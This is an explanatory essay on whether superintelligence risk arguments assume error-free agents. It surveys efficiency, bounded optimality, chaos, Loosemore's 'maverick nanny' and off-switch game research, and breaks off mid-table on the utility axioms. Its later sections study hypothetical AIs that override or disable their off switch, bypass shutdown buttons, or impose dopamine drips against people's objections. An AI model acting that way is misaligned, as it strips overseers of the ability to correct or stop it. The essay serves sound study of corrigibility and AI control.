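# Do arguments about superintelligence assume it will be error-free?

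## What it would mean to be error-free

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. Nobody has built one, so much of what researchers say about its dangers comes from theory. They describe an agent with certain goals, work out what it would do, and ask whether people could stop it or live safely beside it. The agent in these arguments tends to have consistent preferences, see the best means to its ends, and make no mistakes. Real machines do make mistakes, including strong ones, which raises the question of how much of the theory depends on assuming an agent that doesn't.

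Whether mistakes would make an AI safer or more dangerous depends on which mistakes it makes. If an AI needed a long and flawless plan to take power, ordinary mistakes might protect people, or at least leave them a failed attempt to learn from. But a powerful AI with harmless aims could cause a disaster by accident.

People in this debate also mean quite different things by "error-free". At least five ideals go under that name.

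| Ideal | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Every true fact, including facts about the future | Knowing the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun |
| Drawing every consequence | Everything that follows logically from what the agent already knows | Reading a private encryption key straight off the matching public key |
| Coherent preferences | Preferences consistent enough to count as maximising one expected utility | Never preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
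| Efficiency relative to humans | No error that humans could systematically predict in advance | A chess program whose odd-looking moves never turn out to be blunders that a novice could have spotted |
| Reliability over many actions | Success at every step of a long series | Writing ten thousand lines of code without a bug |

An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Even an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps in a row, if its errors are independent and it can't repair them.

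An agent could meet some of these ideals without meeting the others. If it knew everything, including mathematics, it would have no consequences left to deduce, and it would make no false estimates that a human could catch. But it could still have circular preferences or a shaky robot arm. A perfect reasoner with few facts would draw every conclusion those facts support and still not know next month's weather.

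Coherent preferences imply almost nothing about competence: an agent could rank every outcome consistently while believing that the Moon is a hundred metres away. Strict coherence does lean on perfect deduction, because an agent that fails to notice that two descriptions pick out the same gamble may value them differently. (Whether capable agents must have coherent preferences at all is a dispute of its own, about bets that drain money from inconsistent agents.)

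Efficiency relative to humans doesn't require full knowledge or perfect deduction, but the agent's preferences must be consistent enough for "better by its own lights" to mean something. Efficiency and reliability don't imply each other. An agent that fails at half its attempts at a hard task can still be efficient, so long as no human could have foreseen the errors or found a better plan. A program can do one job for years without a failure, but in a way that any engineer could improve. Infallibility, which means never being wrong in belief or action, is stronger than any of the five.

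### Efficiency relative to humans

Four of these ideals come from older fields such as logic, economics and engineering, while efficiency relative to humans comes from the debate about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on that risk, defined it in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't predict whether its estimates are too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

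Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate will almost certainly be wrong. But if you believe the estimate will be 10% too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning that led you to that belief and make the correction itself. If $N$ is the true number and $A$ is the agent's estimate, epistemic efficiency means that your best forecast of $A - N$, given everything you know, is zero. The actual error could still be enormous.

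The analogy here is with the efficient markets hypothesis, the economists' claim that the prices of heavily traded assets already reflect what traders know. Share prices are often wrong, and sometimes they crash, but almost nobody can reliably say a month ahead which companies in the S&P 500 will move by 10% and in which direction. People are sceptical of anyone who claims to have a method for doing this, and Yudkowsky wants them to be at least as sceptical of anyone who expects to out-guess an efficient agent.

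The instrumental half works as a rule for criticising stories about AI, and many film plots break it. In the standard thought experiment, an AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you can see that plan Y would yield more paperclips, you can conclude that it won't choose X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden merit. You can't conclude that it will choose Y, because it may have found something better than either.

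Perfect tic-tac-toe players already meet this standard. Chess programs were far better than every human when Yudkowsky wrote, but he declined to call them efficient relative to humanity, because a strong player with time to think might occasionally find a better move than the program's. The same programs were efficient relative to a novice, who should conclude from a seemingly bad move that he or she has missed something on the board. A companion article, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, compares two generations of chess engine. An observer of a 1985 program could notice quirks, such as moving the queen more often than winning required. An unaided amateur watching a 2015 program can find no such quirks, and can explain any move only by assuming that it probably helps to win.

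The same article cautions against overestimating what an efficient agent can do. It compares the agent to a time machine that checks the future and outputs whichever action leads to the most paperclips, but notes that this comparison is too strong. A time machine could produce a 4096-bit encryption key at once because that key is the answer that works, while a bounded superintelligence would have to compute it.

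Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* uses the Sun as the star, and its estimators are aliens with millennia of extra science. The aliens will miscount the atoms but won't forget that hydrogen is light. Yudkowsky and Soares call this property "relative efficiency" and illustrate it with Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish, a leading chess program, against which he may well make losing moves. They add that a modest advantage in skill isn't enough, because a player who is only somewhat better than you will still make blunders that you correctly recognise. The gap has to be so wide that when you see an apparent mistake, you doubt your own analysis first.

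### How much rests on it

Efficiency is a far weaker assumption than infallibility, but it is still a strong one, and a commenter on the original Arbital article objected that few arguments need it. Yudkowsky had argued that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. His evidence was that a firm's share price often jumps when it fires a bad chief executive, which shows that outsiders had seen the mistake for years. The commenter replied that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. People who worry about AI, the commenter said, usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way.

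The reply on Arbital defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, with precedents in markets and games, and as a short answer to anyone whose imagined AI overlooks an obvious plan. But it also conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Many conclusions drawn from efficiency might therefore hold under a weaker assumption, and someone has to check each one.

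The reply also suggested that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This conflicts with the article above it, which describes superhuman chess programs as not yet efficient relative to humans. The article seems right. To beat every human at chess, a program needs to make fewer and smaller mistakes than its opponents over a whole game, but it can still occasionally make one that a grandmaster would spot.

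Another commenter tried to derive efficiency directly from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It could then predict any error that humans could predict, and would already have corrected it. The argument depends on the second premise, which is doubtful. A system can be better than humans at almost everything and still miss some of its own faults that humans could find. Outsiders have an advantage when they can choose the situation and take their time studying the system, and researchers have used that advantage to beat superhuman Go programs repeatedly.

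Unlike a market, a single mind also has no rivals who profit from correcting its errors. People who notice a predictable error in a share price make money by trading on it, and their trades remove the error. If an AI could find a bias by checking for it, the bias would go away only if the AI ran the check.

Efficiency is still relevant to danger. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists what an agent that is efficient relative to human civilisation could do, including using any tactic a human can think of and anticipating any tactic a human has thought of. The article calls efficiency sufficient but not necessary for these abilities. But assuming that an AI makes fewer errors doesn't always mean assuming a more dangerous one. A commenter on Arbital argued that many of the safety problems described there are hard precisely because the AI is not yet efficient, above all in its predictions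 about people. An AI that reliably understood what its operators wanted and how they would react would spare them one class of accidents. An earlier commenter had similarly said that assuming an agent smarter in every way "simply makes the safety problem easier".

### The best program for a given machine

Whether an AI runs a given check depends partly on what else it could do with the time. The economist Herbert Simon built a research programme on this fact. He called it bounded rationality, which means reasoning well within limits of time, memory, computation and information. Much of his work concerned agents that "satisfice", meaning they choose the first option they find that meets a preset standard.

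In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) sought a more exact account, and began by distinguishing four notions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given its information. It doesn't need to know everything, because the expectation is based on its own beliefs, so it can still lose a good bet. But computing which action to choose takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program plays the right move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long to find it. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of thinking and acting, but deciding how to think also takes time and is often harder than the original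 problem.

The fourth notion is bounded optimality, and Russell and Subramanian reach it by changing what gets optimised. They stop looking for the best action and look for the best program. Given a machine $M$ and an environment $E$, let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that the machine can run, and let $V$ be the expected utility that a program earns when it runs there. The bounded-optimal program is

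$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Some program always meets this standard, at least when the set of programs is finite, whereas there may be no program that is perfectly rational. But even the best program still makes mistakes. If a chess machine has five seconds a move, the best program it can run will misplay positions that a longer search would have solved. Another program might handle one of those positions correctly, but it would do no better overall.

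Because $V$ is an average, the best program may handle common situations quickly and certain rare situations badly every time. An opponent who can steer events into one of those rare situations can then make the program perform badly, unless $E$ already includes such opponents. So a machine could be bounded-optimal and also exploitable, meaning that it has a weakness an opponent can find and use repeatedly. It wouldn't then be efficient relative to that opponent.

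Real systems will probably fall short of even this standard. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that finding a provably bounded-optimal program is itself typically intractable, and that it isn't obvious which set of expected problems the designer should optimise for.

Such limits can do more than add a little noise to the ideal agent's behaviour. Russell and Subramanian mention a case from game theory in which they change the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual cooperation. When unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is betrayal throughout, because betrayal is the better choice in the last round, therefore in the second-last, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium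 exists if the players are simple machines, with fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. A theorem about unlimited agents may therefore be false of limited ones, and each case has to be checked separately.

### Errors that no machine could avoid

More computing power would remove some of the errors above, but not those that come from chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a series of pieces in 2023 on what this means for a superintelligence. The clearest example is a calculation in Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023).

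Heninger strips the game down to three round disks in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a ball that bounces between them at constant speed. Each disk has radius $R$, and the gaps between disks are at least $L$. Imagine two launches whose paths run parallel, a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. They strike the curved edge of the first disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions, and the difference in angle is at least $d_0/R$. Reflection doubles it. The paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of at least $2d_0/R$ to each other, and by the time they have crossed the gap they are at least $(2L/R)\,d_0$ apart. Every further bounce multiplies the separation again, so after $N$ bounces

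$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} d_0.$$

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the uncertainty in the ball's path grows by a factor of 5 per bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one path hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk. Nobody can predict where the ball will be, even though its motion follows the rules of school geometry exactly.

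Heninger treats the width of an atom as a hard limit on how precisely anyone could place the ball. That is debatable, since gravitational-wave detectors register far smaller movements in large mirrors, but it hardly matters because errors grow exponentially with each bounce. Placing the ball a billion times more precisely would make only about 13 more bounces predictable. A superintelligence with better cameras and machining might out-predict people at the eighth bounce, as Heninger allows, but its predictions would soon fail too.

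Weather is similar. Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that large simulations of the atmosphere forecast well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from local historical averages. Statistics like these often still hold when particular predictions fail, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at finding them.

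Chaos therefore rules out knowing everything, and it limits reliability wherever success depends on how a chaotic process turns out. It does not affect efficiency relative to humans, because humans can't predict the ball either. The size of a superintelligence's advantage will vary from task to task. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Chess leaves a lot of room for improvement on human play, and machines now play it better than people do. Pinball leaves almost no room past a few bounces, because neither people nor machines can predict the ball that far ahead.

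This rules out one kind of takeover story, in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that alters someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories for killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee that chain, but as AI Impacts acknowledges, few people's worries depend on such a story. In a more serious scenario, an AI manipulates a person by simulating their brain, trying out thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the one that works. Chaos in networks of neurons can make detailed prediction fail within a second, which would defeat this method. However, it is unsettled how much that chaos affects behaviour, and manipulation doesn't require a brain simulation, since people manipulate one another every day without one.

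The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because long-range planning depends more on rules of thumb than on raw intelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagined an AI that matched the output of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. The commenter argued that this AI would not be omniscient but would still have a vast lead over humanity. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also concludes that the limits are real but wouldn't stop such a system from outsmarting humanity.

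Most of the replies to Heninger rely on the difference between predicting and steering. Good pinball players control the ball rather than forecast its bounces. They catch it on a flipper, shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the chaotic part of the table as far as they can. A commenter on the pinball post made the general point that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

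This seems right, and it weakens any argument that an agent cannot succeed just because it cannot predict. But steering a chaotic system requires continued contact with it, because the agent can't count on the system staying where it left it. People seeding clouds to influence the weather would have to adjust what they do daily as new uncertainties grow, and the pinball player has to get the ball back to redirect it.

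## An AI that knows it can be wrong: the nanny scenario and the off-switch game

A superintelligence would presumably know that its predictions can fail and that its reasoning has limits. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore used this premise to argue that the best-known stories of AI disaster describe an impossible machine, one that nobody can outwit but that cannot conceive of its own mistakes.

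The nanny in the title is an AI whose programmers told it to make people happy. It works out that the surest way is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, and does so over their objections. The psychologist Gary Marcus had sketched the scenario in *The New Yorker* in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had published a version in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are content to sit in jars. In a related story of Yudkowsky's, an AI that has learned to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy would be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore tried to turn that objection into a proof.

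### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore traces these stories to one kind of design, "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores knowledge as explicit statements, derives more by rules, splits its goal into subgoals and chooses whatever maximises expected utility. It can hold a conclusion with any degree of confidence, but once it has reached one, it never checks whether its reasoning was faulty, even when the evidence suggests it was. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and claims that the disaster stories depend on it.

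1. The AI in the story is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Any AI that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. The AI reasons from its instruction, "make people happy", to the conclusion that it should put everyone on the drip.
4. The people who wrote the instruction tell it that this conclusion is a mistake.
5. Their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning went wrong, and an AI that knew it was fallible would reconsider.
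6. In the story the AI carries on regardless, so it must treat its conclusions as beyond error.
7. That contradicts step 2, so the AI in the story could not exist.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore says such an AI would understand that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities may be off, and new information can overturn its beliefs. It would also understand that it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. Loosemore expected an AI that noticed the contradiction to make itself safe by redesigning itself to give more weight to context and to checks with its programmers.

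### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

The main reply rejects step 5. Suppose the programmers actually wrote a measure of happiness based on brain chemistry, and the AI does whatever it expects to raise that measure most. It can be uncertain about the dose, the supply of dopamine and whether people will resist. If a chemist shows it that the drug stops working after a month, it will change its plan. It also believes the programmers when they object to the drip, and learns that they meant something else by "happiness". But learning this doesn't change how much the drip raises the measure, so it gives the AI no reason to stop. People treat evolution in much the same way. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who know this still use contraception and don't conclude that they have misunderstood their own desires.

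An AI can doubt its facts and its plans and still have no way to doubt its goal, because the goal is what it judges everything else by. The nanny therefore doesn't have to think itself infallible. One could extend Loosemore's doctrine to cover an AI that never revises its goal, but then the doctrine would no longer conflict with anything the AI knows about itself, and the contradiction in step 7 would disappear. The prediction that the AI would repair itself also fails, because the nanny would judge any redesign by its current goal, and a nanny that cared about consent would install fewer drips.

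Loosemore's charge is partly right, because the reply to it works only for an AI whose goal is fixed and makes no reference to what anyone meant. If the goal is instead "do what your programmers intend", their protest is evidence about how to achieve it, and an AI that ignored the protest would be making the kind of mistake Loosemore describes. Yudkowsky had considered goals of roughly this kind, and warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check its plans with the programmers would rewire them before asking about the rewiring. That is a fair question about an AI that must get approval before it does anything, but it doesn't apply to an AI that maximises approval, for which rewiring is an effective method. The goal the programmers write determines which of these AIs they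 build, so the danger here is that they write the wrong goal, which can happen without the AI contradicting itself.

Loosemore is also right that the stories took one design for granted. The paper's alternative is a system that chooses its behaviour by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as brains seem to do. It has no single goal statement that could ruin everything if it were wrong. Today's language models are closer to that than to a logic engine, and they can easily explain why a dopamine drip isn't what people mean by happiness. But being able to explain this doesn't mean a system will act on it, since the nanny could have explained it too.

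Yudkowsky argues, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that an AI with such a crude goal may appear to work well during development and turn catastrophic only once it is smarter than its programmers. While it is weak, the best way to produce smiles may be to please people, so its makers may see nothing alarming to correct before it becomes powerful. To turn catastrophic in this way, the AI must be capable and its goal must not be corrected in time, but it doesn't have to fully meet any of the five ideals of error-free behaviour.

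### The off-switch game

If the trouble is a goal that the AI cannot doubt, an obvious remedy is to build an AI that is unsure what its goal should be. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such an AI would let people switch it off. Their AI wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human values. It is considering some action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

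- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the average of $U$ over the AI's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose first that the human always judges correctly. The action then goes ahead when $U$ is positive, and the human stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. The same must hold for the averages:

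$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

If the AI thinks the action might be good or might be bad, deferring to the human is strictly better than acting or switching itself off. The human would prevent the harm that acting might cause and allow the benefit that switching off would lose. This is true even if the AI is very confident that the action is good, as long as it isn't certain.

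The result depends on the human being more likely to switch the AI off when its action is bad than when it is good. If something unrelated to the action triggered the switch, such as a lightning strike, the AI would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the human makes the wrong call 20% of the time, a good action goes ahead 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Deferring is then worth $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$, which is still better than acting or doing nothing. It remains the best option until the human errs about 43% of the time.

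A second AI considers the same action but is wrongly 99% sure that it is good. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and that deferring to the human, who errs 20% of the time, is worth only 7.88, so it overrides the human.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
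| 99% (overconfident) | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.88 |

The overconfident AI would still defer to a perfect judge, but it stops deferring once it thinks that the human errs more than about 2% of the time. More generally, let the action bring a gain $G$ with probability $p$ and a loss $L$ otherwise, and let the human err with probability $e$. Deferring beats acting when

$$(1-p)\,(1-e)\,L \;>\; p\,e\,G,$$

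that is, when the harm that the AI expects the human to catch exceeds the good that it expects the human to block by mistake. As $p$ approaches 1, the expected harm shrinks towards nothing, and even a very small chance of human error is enough to tip the AI into acting.

The AI is poorly calibrated, meaning that it is right less often than its confidence implies. It expects acting to yield 9.7, but the average result is −2. If the action really were good 99% of the time, high confidence would be justified, and overriding a human who errs this often would serve the human better. But the AI can't tell from its confidence alone whether that confidence is justified.

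People usually make fewer mistakes when the stakes are obvious, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. They let $\pi(U)$ stand for the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and suppose that the AI's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

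where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the AI's own best guess. The term with $\sigma^2$ grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how well the human tells good actions from bad. The subtracted term is what the AI would expect to lose if the human's overrulings had nothing to do with $U$. When the AI has no uncertainty left, only the loss remains, so it defers without loss only to a human who never errs. Sometimes that is what people want. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

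An AI with no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers can't solve the problem by making the AI doubt everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

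### When the AI's model of human values is wrong

In the worked example, one wrong probability made the AI override the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a wrong model of human values could have the same effect. A human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot tries to infer from them how much the human cares about various features of an action. If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its best inference does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to obey only correct orders.

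If the robot's model leaves out features that the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can perform worse than one that follows every order blindly. For example, a delivery robot's model might cover speed and cost but not noise. If a human orders it to take a quieter route at night that is slower and more expensive, no weighting of speed and cost can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a human error and ignores it. As Milli and colleagues put it, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

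They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders (ten, in their simulations) while checking how often its model would have led it to do the same. If the match is poor, it goes on obeying. The test catches some faulty models, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes one that it misses. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the human orders the good one, the robot records a perfect prediction and passes the test, then performs the bad one.

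Carey's main example has a smaller fault, a single wrong sign. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error changes the minus to a plus, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, $\theta$ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the human can hope to gain from the rest. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the AI treats the command only as evidence about $\theta$, because its formula values the risky action above the safe one whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1.

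This AI is uncertain about human preferences, much as the off-switch game suggests it should be. But it is uncertain only about the number $\theta$, and the error is in the formula that uses $\theta$. Like the nanny, it can learn a lot from people's objections without ever questioning the part that is wrong. The theorems about deference assume that the AI considers the correct answer possible, and Carey doubts that programmers could ensure this for everything that might matter.

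Whether an AI defers to a human also depends on how it represents its uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a simulated AI learn a human's tastes from 30 noisy choices and then decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. Over 1,000 runs, an AI that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that a robot with a single best estimate is at least as obedient to its first order as any other robot of its kind, because their robot has already heard the order and learned from it. Benavoli and colleagues' AI must decide whether to defer before it hears the human's answer, and an AI with no uncertainty expects to gain nothing by deferring.

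### Misleading signals and private information

An AI with a good model of human values may still not defer to a human if it might misread them. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But she might mishear the question or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better by his own estimate to book without asking. If the range is −40 to 60 instead, he can tolerate misleading answers about 31% of the time.

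If Rob's starting beliefs are accurate, not asking does Alice no harm on average, but it could harm her if they aren't. Designers therefore have to get the AI's starting beliefs about human values right, which Neth suspects is as hard as writing those values down correctly. Making the AI uncertain about its goal was supposed to spare them that task. The example shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how often an AI would refuse, and Neth grants that an AI might almost always defer. A single refusal could still matter a great deal if the action were irreversible. Proofs that do guarantee obedience rest on demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves such a guarantee for a value-learning AI, but one of its conditions is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

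Neth's other argument concerns an AI that doubts its own reasoning, the kind of doubt that Loosemore expected to make an AI listen. Deferring is attractive because it brings information, and according to a theorem, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. But the theorem assumes an agent that is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is intractable for large problems, so a real AI would have to approximate, and a sophisticated one would know that it might make mistakes. Self-doubt can therefore make an AI less willing to defer, because it can sometimes have good reason to turn down free information from which it might draw the wrong conclusion.

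An AI may also have reason to act without asking even when neither it nor the human makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI different information. In its example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has found is for the old system or the new one. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the AI always asks, the pair can average a payoff of at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, partly because the human can now infer from the question that the code is new. Giving the human more information can also make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three operating systems,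 this happened when the human could see the full version number, and the payoff rose from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that already knows everything the human knows, including what the human wants, loses nothing by never asking. A superintelligence could come close to that position as it learned about people. It also might not need the off switch to learn. In the original game, the human's decision was the only source of information, but an AI with other sources could disable the switch, study those and then decide, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this as a separate condition on deference, alongside calibration. So an AI's reasons to defer may fade as it becomes more capable. That would be harmless if it understood human values correctly, but otherwise people would have lost their means of correcting it.

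In all these failures, the AI decides whether to obey by estimating whether obeying is worthwhile, and Carey would rather not leave shutdown to that estimate. If fixed code shuts the AI down on command, the human in the wrong-sign example can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it disobeys. This scores 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the rest. But the faulty AI will bypass the point where the button works if it can, because doing so also scores higher under its formula. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in an AI with no incentive to remove or avoid it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) try to give the AI an incentive to obey shutdown by ranking obedience above the task, so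 that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it.

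## Money pumps: must a capable agent have consistent preferences?

Every AI in the off-switch game chooses by expected utility. Companies don't build today's language models by writing down a utility function, so anyone who expects a future AI to choose this way needs a reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay for Arbital. They argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. A capable agent would stop doing that, and an observer could then describe it as maximising expected utility.

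### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. It has a glass of juice and £10, and it will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. A trader makes three offers in a row:

| Trade | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | juice | £10.00 |
| 1 | juice and a penny | coffee | £9.99 |
| 2 | coffee and a penny | tea | £9.98 |
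| 3 | tea and a penny | juice | £9.97 |

The agent has its juice back and is three pence poorer. If the trader keeps going, the agent will have a single penny left after 333 rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump. In every trade, the agent preferred what it got to what it gave up, but it would have done better to refuse them all. Its strategy is "dominated", meaning another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.

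Cyclic preferences can be wasteful even when nobody exploits them. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, so they waste a lot of time taking taxis from one to the next. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would end the waste, so the argument gives no reason to adopt one ranking over another.

A utility function needs numbers as well as a ranking. Yudkowsky derives them using the example of a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs \$1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs \$100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more lives and kept \$900,000. To avoid all waste of this kind, the administrator has to act as if a life had one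 consistent price (leaving aside options too large for the budget), even if they find the idea repugnant or never think of a price.

Gambles require a further kind of consistency. Most people would rather have \$1 million for certain than a 90% chance of \$5 million. Most people would also rather have a 45% chance of \$5 million than a 50% chance of \$1 million. Economists call this pair of choices the Allais paradox, because no utility function $u$ allows both. If winning nothing is worth 0, the two choices require

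$$u(1) > 0.9\,u(5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\,u(1) < 0.45\,u(5),$$

with prizes in millions. Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives the opposite of the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by noticing that the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front. Suppose someone faces a coin toss that leads either to nothing or to the certain million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to replace the million with the 90% chance of \$5 million. If the coin lands well, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to switch back, so they have spent two pennies to get the option they started with.

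### What the axioms prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit expected utility. Their theorem has four axioms and covers preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
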